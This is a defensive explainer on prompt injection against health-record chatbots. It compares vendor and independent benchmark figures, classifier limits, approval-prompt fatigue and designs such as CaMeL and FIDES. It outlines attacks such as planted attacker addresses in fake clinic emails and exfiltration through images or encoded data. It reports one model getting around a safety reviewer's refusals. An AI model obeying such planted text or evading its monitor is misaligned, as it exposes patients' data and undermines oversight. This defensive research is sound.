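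The model has the whole context when it makes this judgement, including the user's request and the marks around outside text, but it can misjudge either. It ranks a prompt that the user copied from a stranger's website as the user's own words. A false clinical note like those Sakib and colleagues tested contains no instruction for the model to rank.

OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for injections that work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the defence held against attacks hidden in third-party content 99.79% of the time, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. The defence held 99.99% of the time against users who tried to override higher-ranked instructions.

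A larger model isn't automatically harder to fool. Indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often against GPT-5.6 Terra (3.32% on average) and GPT-5.6 Luna (2.94%) than against Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

The 0.21% figure probably makes Astra look more resistant to injection than it is, because GPT-Red supplied attacks for both the training and the test. For its jailbreak tests, in which a user tries to get forbidden help, OpenAI also used attackers that weren't involved in training, but it doesn't describe doing so for these injection tests.

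Another experiment in the same system card gives some evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar settings. OpenAI gave the models a browsing task in a closed environment with a simulated message board, whose posts encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

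Google has made similar progress from a much worse starting point. SecurityWeek reported on an automated attack that kept adjusting its wording to find a version that worked. In an email scenario, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on such attacks. Both models are old now, and a mailbox assistant that fails half the time isn't safe, but Google achieved this reduction without redesigning the assistant.

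### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

An input classifier is a separate model that reads an email or web page and estimates whether it contains an injection. Google uses such classifiers for Gemini and also has a system that asks the user to confirm certain actions. The classifier can remove a hostile email before the main model reads it, in which case the defence doesn't rely on the main model resisting the injection.

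An input classifier can miss attacks because it may know little about what the user is trying to do. "Please send the attached results to Dr Patel" is normal in a referral letter but dangerous in a stranger's email. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier by resembling a request to a colleague. Attackers also keep finding new wording, so Google uses human testers to look for attacks that its current defences miss.

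Because almost all email is harmless, even an accurate classifier can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 documents contain an injection, and a classifier catches 90% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless documents. It catches nine attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its warnings are real. If it deletes everything it flags, the patient loses about 1,000 harmless documents, perhaps including appointment letters. If it asks the user about each one, the user soon learns to click "continue" without checking.

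An action classifier checks each action the model proposes, such as sending an email, and allows or blocks it before it is carried out. It can block an attack without recognizing the hostile letter, for example when the user asked for a summary and the model is about to email a stranger. It is less useful when the dangerous action resembles the requested one, as when the user asks the chatbot to send results to the doctor and the letter contains a false address for the doctor.

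*Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic's post about its coding agent, reports results for this kind of filter. The filter blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Most of those were the agent's own mistakes, so the miss rate for deliberate attacks could be higher or lower.

The software also has to enforce the filter's decision. In OpenAI's Codex, a second model called Auto-review can block risky commands. When OpenAI tested how the main model responded to a refusal, Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured setup. Astra never tried to get around a refusal. A model following instructions in a hostile letter might be more likely to keep trying than one that is only trying to finish a task.

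### Why fixed tests mislead

Many researchers test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It puts an assistant in simulated settings, including an office with email and a calendar, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, in which a task's data contains an injection. Code checks whether the assistant completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

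It is important to measure both attack success and task completion, because a defence can easily stop attacks by making the assistant useless. In the original tests with GPT-4o, an input classifier reduced the attack success rate from around half to about 8%. But it flagged so much harmless data that the share of tasks the assistant completed when it was not under attack also fell, from about 69% to about 41%. Newer classifiers make fewer such mistakes, but claims about blocked attacks should still be read alongside the task completion rate.

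Researchers can add attacks to AgentDojo, but many have reported results only for the attack wording that comes with it. Those results show how a defence copes with attacks that its makers could study in advance. A determined thief would use an adaptive attack, which is adjusted to the particular defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, including special prompts, additional training and filters. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Using attacks adapted to each defence, the researchers achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together defeated every defence they faced.

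The attackers in that study had expertise, computing power and many attempts, and in some cases they could inspect the model's internal workings. A thief who targets one patient's ChatGPT account has less of all these. However, someone who finds a wording that works can sell it or send it to a million people, so one skilled attacker may be enough. The study also tested defences individually, mostly on models smaller or older than today's, whereas companies now combine several.

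Later tests suggest that the combined defences of large companies are much harder to break, though people still break them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios covering coding, computer use and tool use. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user showed no sign of it.

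Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. They worked against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both very capable and very vulnerable.

Even at a success rate of 3.2%, the average participant succeeded about 19 times, and an attacker who can try again needs only one success. But attacks that work on one model don't always work on others. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked against Qwen, a Chinese open model, and none of them worked on any closed model in the competition. An attack that a thief develops on a free model may therefore fail against ChatGPT.

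Gray Swan now runs the competition regularly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company built it with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government counterpart and the main AI developers, and held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. The report, on a model from the AI company Reflection, also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in the software that customers use. The contest addresses a weakness in most tests, which leave out parts of the finished product.

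### The figures for late-2026 models

The latest results cover some of the models behind today's chatbots, but the companies present them in very different ways.

OpenAI tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions in early 2026. With Astra's safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for Sol. People had written the attacks months earlier for other models and hadn't adapted them to Astra, so someone targeting Astra directly might succeed more often.

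OpenAI has also stopped reporting its older "Connectors" injection test, because recent models score so well that it no longer distinguishes them. That makes sense for comparing models, but it leaves people who want to connect a hospital account with no published figure for the kind of product they will use.

Some recent Claude models come in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the 5.2 versions are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, and in September it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

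Adaptive attacks in coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against the June model and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that analysed the system card. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

The adversarial robustness section of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is about jailbreaks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. A model can be good at refusing dangerous requests from its user and still follow malicious instructions in a letter it reads, so jailbreak results don't show how well it resists prompt injection.

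PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, an outside test from November, compares all three companies' models. It adds attacks to long professional tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. The attacks imitate ones the firm has found in real products. They succeeded least often against Gemini 4 Carbon (2.4%) and most often against Grok 4.5 (91.4%).

| Test | Model and attack success rate | Attempts | Kind of attack |
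|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% | Average for each query | Automated, by the attacker used in training |
| Gray Swan's attacks, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% | At least one success in 15 | Fixed set from earlier contests |
| FrontierBreach, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 10.0%; GPT-6 Astra: 7.6%; Gemini 4 Argon: 4.3%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 2.4% | 5 | Generated in advance from known attacks |
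| Anthropic's coding test, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 0.41% | 200 per scenario | Adaptive |
| Anthropic's computer-use test, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 57.1% with safeguards | At least one success in 200 | Adaptive |

Ranking the rows of this table from best to worst would be misleading, because the same model, Astra, appears three times with rates from 0.21% to 8.5%.

The number of attempts accounts for some of the difference. In Anthropic's February test, as VentureBeat reported, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 95% of the time. The much slower rise in the test means that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed all 200 times in others,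 so the average doesn't describe either group well.

The setting can matter even more. In the same tests, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but some attacks succeeded when it operated a computer through the screen, where a web page can show it almost anything. A health connector falls between these two settings, since it reads free text from many people but allows fewer actions than full computer use.

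The choice of attacks also affects the result. Gray Swan's set contains attacks that worked on models from early 2026, so later models could have been trained on similar ones. PromptArmor sells security services and advertises its benchmark as the most successful at breaking leading models, so it has a reason to look for attacks that weren't covered in the models' training. Anthropic's models did best on the Gray Swan benchmark in June but ranked behind Google's and OpenAI's on FrontierBreach in November. Both the models and the attacks had changed by then, so the two results don't contradict each other.

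Even within FrontierBreach, some of the ranking may be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for Gemini 4 Argon (1.4% to 7.2%) and Astra (3.8% to 11.4%) overlap, so their order could easily reverse in a second test. Larger differences are more reliable. Astra's 7.6% is far below Sol's 33.3%, which agrees with the improvement OpenAI found in its own tests.

These rates are therefore useful for choosing a chatbot when they come from the same test with the same number of attempts. They don't measure the chance that a particular patient's records will leak, which also depends on how many hostile documents the chatbot reads and what it can do with the records.

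### What approval prompts can and can't catch

A confirmation prompt lets the user check an action against facts the model doesn't have, such as that their doctor retired last year or that nobody asked for the results to go to a Gmail address. Training and filters can't supply those facts. But the check works only if the prompt appears and shows the relevant details.

In some products, the model controls when an approval prompt appears. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions about when to stop for approval. OpenAI tested the agents with and without this policy in simulated workplaces, on tasks that had confusing instructions and complicated permissions but could all be completed safely.

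| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized outside messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped Sol a great deal with purchases and less with leaks, and it made no clear difference to Astra's leaks. A purchase is an obvious point to request approval, while private data can go out in a step that seems routine, such as filling in a form. The tests measured accidents rather than attacks, and a model fooled by a letter might treat the transfer as already approved and go ahead without checking with the user. An approval prompt that ordinary software shows before every email doesn't have this weakness.

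#### Habituation

People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it. Anderson and colleagues (2015) showed security warnings to volunteers in a brain scanner and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second viewing. Vance and colleagues (2018) found that phone users heeded permission warnings less over three weeks. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

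A warning's design also affects whether people heed it. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about insecure connections, while Firefox users clicked past 33%. Users of both browsers clicked past less than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. So people don't ignore every warning, and they pay more attention to those that appear rarely and usually signal a real threat.

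Most of the evidence for AI agents comes from coding. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's post on auto mode. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably fine, and a careful user who refused only the bad ones would also have a high approval rate. But when "yes" is nearly always the right answer, people get into the habit of clicking it without checking.

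People also turn off approval prompts as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many had switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. A programmer who steps in late can still undo a bad change to a file, but a patient can't retrieve medical records that the agent has already emailed.

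No comparable study of health connectors appears to be public, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

#### What a useful prompt shows

"Allow ChatGPT to use Gmail?" gives the user nothing to check. To catch an attack, the prompt has to show the exact data, the exact recipient and where the recipient's address came from. For example:

> Send "LDL 160, atorvastatin 40 mg" to records-desk@example.com? You have never written to this address. It comes from an email you received on Tuesday.

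A user who asked only for a summary of the week's mail would have a good chance of noticing that something was wrong. ChatGPT already does part of this for web requests. Its Safe Url warning shows the information a link would send, according to Blockchain News.

Ordinary software should fill in these details from the pending action, because hostile text can influence a description written by the model. In 2025, the security firm Checkmarx used outside text to make a dangerous command look harmless in Claude Code's approval prompt. The software should also refuse to send data in a form the user can't read. In the ShadowLeak attack, the model encoded an employee's details before sending them, so the user couldn't have recognised them in an approval prompt that displayed the encoded string.

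Long messages are harder to check because few people will reread a two-page letter to an insurer in a small approval window. The software could highlight items from the medical record, but it would miss a diagnosis that the model had reworded.

#### What "always allow" gives up

A user who selects "always allow" approves future actions without knowing what they will be. They may only have meant to let the chatbot send a weekly training plan to a running partner, but depending on how the product defines the permission, it could also cover a message triggered six months later by malicious instructions in a letter. The user loses the chance to notice a strange recipient, an unnecessary diagnosis or a request they didn't make. They may also lose the only sign of an attack, since the attacks in Gray Swan's competition had to leave no trace in the reply.

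Someone who has to approve 20 harmless lookups a day will probably pay little attention to the 21st, so approval prompts may work better if harmless lookups don't trigger them. ChatGPT's default follows this reasoning by asking only before sensitive steps.

For medical records, it helps to treat reading and sending separately. A user who asks mainly about old lab results could always allow reading in chats where the chatbot has no access to the web or a mailbox. In a chat that includes strangers' email, a prompt before reading is more useful, because refusing keeps the records out of the context. Sending should need approval every time, because the harm from one mistake is permanent and most people email their medical results rarely enough that approving won't become a habit.

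### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams on the web. The same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there may never be a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. It advised designers to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds, and to consider whether a language model is suitable at all if they can't accept the remaining risk. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) also states that no model is completely immune.

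All three statements are older than Astra and the current Claude and Gemini models, and defences have improved quickly since then. The attack success rate in OpenAI's own test fell from 3.77% to 0.21% within a few months, and none of the 720 attacks in Anthropic's August test of its coding agent succeeded. If rates keep falling this fast, prompt injection could become a rare nuisance for ordinary users, much as spam did after filters improved.

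But the agencies and companies were talking about a guarantee, and a falling attack success rate doesn't provide one. The fix for SQL injection keeps working no matter who attacks or how many times they try. Astra's resistance lacks that guarantee because it comes from training, which may not cover a new kind of attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives a reason to be cautious about low rates, since most of the defences it broke had also started with rates near zero.

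How much this matters depends on the harm a single failure can do. A chatbot that summarizes newsletters and fails once in 500 hostile messages gives the user a bad summary. If it can also read a psychiatric history and send email, the same failure could reveal something the patient has told nobody else. A patient has good reason to prefer the more robust model, but it would be unwise to give that model unrestricted access to both the records and outgoing email based on a 0.21% test result.

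## System designs that limit what a deceived model can do

To "email my latest blood results to my doctor", a chatbot needs access to both the patient's records and outgoing email. Designers can make this safer by assuming that a hidden instruction will sometimes fool the model and using ordinary code to limit what it can do when that happens.

### Least access

The simplest limit is to give the chatbot only the data and powers that the current task needs. To answer "How has my cholesterol changed?", a connector could return the last four LDL values with their dates and leave out the visit notes. A psychiatric history in those notes would then never enter the chatbot's context, so an attacker couldn't steal it from there.

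Anthropic built a version of this into Claude's medical records connector. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, reported that Claude requests only the categories of record most likely to matter, such as medications or recent lab reports, and can ask the user before it looks further back. This reduces accidental exposure, but by that description Claude picks the categories, so malicious instructions in a letter might cause it to request others. A connector that blocked everything outside the categories the user had approved would be harder to bypass.

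Designers can also make connections read-only. If the chatbot can read a mailbox but not send from it, a hostile email can't trick it into sending data out from that mailbox, though other routes may remain. Another option is to limit what a tool returns. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a booking assistant should see when the user is free but not read the descriptions of calendar events, which an outsider could have written. The assistant then can't tell the user what an appointment is about.

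Permission can also expire when a task ends, which helps against instructions planted in the chatbot's memory. If access to the records ended after Monday's question, a chatbot that followed a planted instruction on Thursday would have to request permission again, and the user could question the request. However, users would have to approve access more often, and people learn to click through such requests. HealthEx, which supplies the records to Claude, lets users revoke access at any time, but this helps only those who remember to do it.

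### CaMeL, step by step

Giving the model only the access it needs doesn't determine who should receive the blood results, because the task requires sending them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that handles this by tracking where each piece of data came from. It extends Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between a privileged model, which plans and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and can't use tools.

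Suppose the doctor's address isn't in the user's contacts, so the chatbot has to find it in an email from the clinic. An attacker has sent a convincing imitation of such an email. The attacker uses hidden text in it to give their own address as the doctor's and to ask for the psychiatric notes as well.

**The plan.** The privileged model sees the user's sentence and nothing else. It turns the sentence into a short program, written in a restricted form of the programming language Python, which might look like this:

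```
results = get_latest_results("blood")
letter  = find_latest_email("my doctor")
address = quarantined_model("Find the doctor's address",
                            letter, type=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body=results)
```

The privileged model wrote the program without reading the letter, so the attacker can't have influenced its steps. None of them opens the psychiatric notes, and text in the letter can't add one that does.

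An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time and labels every value with its source and who may read it.

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `results` | Hospital record | The user and the doctor |
| `letter` | Email from outside, untrusted | The user and the sender |
| `address` | Taken from `letter`, so also untrusted | The user and the sender |

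The quarantined model reads the letter, is deceived by the hidden text and returns the attacker's address. It can return only an email address, so it cannot pass on the request for psychiatric notes.

Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that allows or denies the action. This policy allows emails only to addresses the user trusts. The attacker's address came from an untrusted letter and isn't on the user's list of trusted addresses, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user about it.

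Willison's original design would have sent the results to the attacker, even with a correct plan and a quarantined model that had no tools, because nothing checked the address that model returned. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledged the flaw and welcomed a fix that doesn't rely on another model to spot attacks.

The labels record where an address came from, not whether it is right, so the doctor's real address would have failed the same check even if the clinic's email had been genuine. The practical fix is to save the doctor's address once, from a source the user trusts. The chatbot can then send the results to the saved address without asking the user.

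This design also improves privacy, because the privileged model never sees the records. A company could run that model on its servers and run the quarantined model, which has an easier task, on the user's device. The company would then learn that someone wanted to send blood results to a doctor, but not what the results were.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a design from Microsoft researchers that is related to CaMeL. Both designs label data by source and sensitivity and use ordinary code to enforce where data with each label may go, an approach called information-flow control. FIDES lets the model choose its next step as it goes along, whereas CaMeL fixes the program at the start.

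FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model by default. When the chatbot fetches an email, the model receives a placeholder instead of the body. It can pass the placeholder to another tool or have an isolated model answer a question about the contents. It can also open the email, but the software then marks the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions, such as scheduling a payment, unless the policy makes an exception.

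The software applies two main rules. Under the first, an action must come from a trusted context. Under the second, everyone who receives a piece of data must have permission to read it. If a message *z* combines *x* and *y*, only people who may read both can read the result:

R(*z*) = R(*x*) ∩ R(*y*)

For example, the user and their doctor are allowed to read a lab result, and the user and their partner are allowed to read the family calendar. Only the user may read a message that combines the two, so the second rule stops the chatbot from sending it to the doctor or the partner. In the blood results example, sending the results to the attacker's address breaks both rules, because the address came from an untrusted letter and its owner isn't a permitted reader.

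Some tasks depend on what an untrusted letter contains, such as "if the clinic wants a follow-up, remind me to book it". For these, FIDES can restrict the isolated model to answering yes or no. A hostile letter can still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to forward the mailbox. The designer has to decide which actions may depend on such an answer, because a wrong one could set a harmless reminder or cancel a patient's operation.

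### Six patterns for designers

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for building such limits into an assistant. In all six, once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. The table applies each pattern to medical records.

| Pattern | Example with medical records | What a hostile document can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "show latest results", and never reads what comes back | Nothing through the model |
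| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it reads anything | Change the content of an email the user asked for |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each letter and reports only whether it mentions statins | Get itself counted wrongly |
| Dual model | One model plans, and another reads without tools | Falsify the details the reader extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Alter text that passes through the program |
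| Context minimization | The software turns the request into a database search, then removes the request from the context | Mislead a model that reads the search results |

Context minimization is mainly a defence against prompts that people copy from strangers, which CaMeL and FIDES trust because they arrive in the user's own message. If the copied prompt is removed before the model writes its answer, it can't control what the answer contains, though it can still distort the search.

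Two of the ten case studies are medical, though both concern users who try to manipulate a chatbot rather than letters used to attack a patient. In one, a chatbot answers questions about a medicine by displaying passages from its leaflet. The user sees only text from the leaflet, but a malicious prompt could still make the chatbot leave out a contraindication. In the other, the chatbot must enter a patient's symptoms into a form with no free text. The same approach would suit a referral letter, because a form with fields only for the date, the clinic and the test has no field for an instruction such as "also send last year's notes".

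### Security, usefulness and cost

CaMeL and FIDES stop attacks in tests, but agents using them complete fewer tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports CaMeL's published results and its own test of Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. The figures below come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

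| Design and model | Successful attacks, undefended → defended | Tasks completed, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, o3 | Defended: none of the kinds it covers | 84% → 77% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| Progent, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

The rows use different models, so they don't show which design is best. The FIDES completion rates are simple averages across the four settings, measured without attacks. They look much worse than the paper's summary, in which FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, because that basic agent is given the same policy checks, which greatly reduce the number of tasks it completes. FIDES's completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no checks.

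A better model recovers some of the loss. In the travel setting, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a reasoning model, because o1 was better at working with placeholders. Current models are far more capable than either, so the loss may now be smaller, but some of it comes from FIDES's rules rather than the model's limitations. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

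CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Someone who sends blood results to a doctor twice a year wouldn't notice the increase, but a company with millions of users would. Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task in the test by Narisetty and colleagues.

These designs have also had little testing against attackers who study them first, which is how *The Attacker Moves Second* defeated so many filters and training methods. Narisetty and colleagues tried one such attack on Progent, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. But they build security products of this kind, and they used a weak model, a few tasks and a single attack template. Still, there is good reason to expect fixed checks to hold up better. Clever wording that fools a classifier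 can't change the label on an address, so an attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow.

### What the guarantees leave out

#### Misleading answers

The checks apply to actions, so a false statement in a letter can still reach the user as medical advice. Debenedetti and colleagues state that CaMeL does not protect against such attacks. In a FIDES task that summarizes three emails, one hostile email could make the summary empty without breaking any rule.

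Sakib and colleagues propose a separate check on content, which looks for clinical judgements in a record, tests them against the patient's findings, and has the system decide again without the unsupported ones. On the licensing exam questions, this reduced attack success to 4–7% and changed accuracy on clean records by less than one point. It cost about $2 per 1,000 records. The check itself relies on models, so it reduces the risk but doesn't guarantee protection.

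A chatbot's replies can also leak data. FIDES normally checks tool calls and treats an answer to the user as harmless, but the EchoLeak attack sent data out through an image in an answer. A chatbot that displays images or links therefore needs checks on its replies too, which FIDES allows.

#### Wrong labels and policies

The guarantee holds only if the labels are right. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels were certain to cover every attack in the benchmark. The designer of a hospital connector has no list of attacks to work from. If the designer labels visit notes as trusted because they come from the hospital, a paragraph that a clinician copied from an outside letter becomes trusted too. It would be safer to trust the record's numbers and codes but none of its free text.

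A missing label can be as bad as a wrong one. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to do this.

#### Side channels

An attacker can sometimes learn a secret from what the chatbot does, without receiving the secret itself. Suppose a user asks the chatbot to look up prenatal clinics if a pregnancy test is positive and gyms if it is negative. If the chatbot then visits a clinic's website, whoever runs the site can guess that the test was positive.

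FIDES blocks direct transfers of labelled data but not inferences like this one. Blocking all such inferences would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the chatbot had read something private. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one using an error that an attacker could trigger. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using the design in companies, attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose error handling makes it hard to prove where information can go.

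#### Too many approvals

When a policy can't allow an action, the software often asks the user to approve it. The protection then depends on the user reading the request carefully, even when tired. A careful user can still miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that hides stolen data in a draft email as invisible characters.

### Newer designs

Several 2026 designs try to reduce these drawbacks. Microsoft's Prudentia, a successor to FIDES, tells the planning model the rules so that it can look for a plan that doesn't break them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because an ordinary agent that handles anything important also has to keep asking for permission. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could finish without asking. With the o3-mini model, an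 ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the benchmark) and completed nearly as many tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). In a second benchmark, agents posted comments or upvoted posts on simulated websites, which is much simpler than managing medical correspondence. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6–61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, since the hostile text was no longer there to confuse it.

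Prudentia reduces the number of approvals partly by having the user endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten errands, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten separate actions. This is convenient, but it makes a mistake more serious. If a patient endorses a clinic letter without seeing the hidden text in it, the system then treats that text as trusted too. The tests assumed that people would spot and stop any attack, so they don't measure how often this would go wrong.

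*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the entire program before any of it runs. It translates the program into a map of every path it could take, then uses a standard verification tool to test rules about the whole sequence. A rule might require the user to confirm the recipient before any email goes out. If a path breaks the rule, the tool reports that path and the model rewrites its plan. The chatbot hasn't opened any records by then, so a rejected plan exposes nothing. The map simplifies loops, so the tool sometimes rejects a safe plan.

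Other researchers are applying the same ideas beyond email and calendars. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) is about agents that operate a computer, and *Flowsh* (2026) builds information-flow control into a command line for agents.

Users shouldn't assume that a consumer chatbot has such checks unless its maker describes them. They can ask the maker whether ordinary code, rather than a model, checks where a recipient's address came from before the chatbot sends health data.

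### Why conversation is harder to protect than a fixed task

CaMeL can write the whole program in advance for a request like "Email my latest blood results to my doctor", but not for "What should I do about these results?", because the next step depends on what the results show, what the doctor's letter recommends and what the user says after reading the answer. For the second request, FIDES has to let the model read the letter, which restricts what the model can do afterwards.

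The restriction also builds up over a conversation. Anything the model writes takes on the labels of everything in its context, so one opened letter affects all later turns. After half an hour of discussing letters and web pages, a chatbot under strict rules could still reply but take almost no actions. Starting a new chat would clear the labels, but the chatbot would also lose everything the user had explained.

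Outside text also contains instructions that the user wants the chatbot to follow, such as fasting for 12 hours before a blood test. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 60 tasks that include helpful instructions from third parties and can't be fully planned in advance. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53.3% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 37.8% of the time. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed none of the tasks.

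That zero may understate how well CaMeL can perform. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark, leaves CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because someone would have to write extensive policies for each setting. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, although asking is one way CaMeL handles uncertain cases. Still, the result helps explain CaMeL's good score on AgentDojo, where only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan.

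DRIFT, a more flexible design that starts with a plan but can revise it, completed 30% of the AgentDyn tasks with GPT-4o and let 0.83% of attacks through. It is probably closer to what a general chatbot could offer, but it gives up the guarantee and still loses nearly half of the tasks that GPT-4o completes without it.

### Whether medical records need that flexibility

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think designers should accept narrower assistants built for particular jobs, because general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. Costa and colleagues name medicine, banking and business as fields where defences that only make attacks less likely aren't enough.

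Medical records suit this approach better than most data. Patients often want to look up a value, chart a trend, understand a term or prepare questions for an appointment, and none of these tasks requires the chatbot to send anything. The few tasks that do are predictable, such as sending results to a doctor whose address is on file. A strict design can let the model explain and discuss the records freely but send information only to a short list of people. The user could then no longer make requests like "read the clinic's letters and deal with whatever they ask for", and would have to handle each letter personally.

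That limit seems reasonable for someone who wants to keep a psychiatric history private. It is harder on a person who is too ill to manage appointments, or who looks after a parent with five specialists, because they need help with the letters most. They could let the chatbot draft each reply, then check the recipient themselves.

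## Testing a connection and responding to a suspected leak

Patients who check every recipient by hand can still miss data that leaves through a background web request, and they can't rely on outside inspectors to find it. Christakis's *The health AI agent rush* compared five consumer health products launched between January and March 2026, including those from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. None of the companies had published a detailed security architecture or submitted to independent verification. Developers and security reviewers therefore have to test their own connections.

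### Setting up the test

The tester creates an account for an invented patient and puts a different marker, a made-up value that appears nowhere else, in each data store. If a marker turns up somewhere unexpected, the tester knows what leaked and from which store. Dragos used fake secrets in the same way to trace prompts through suppliers.

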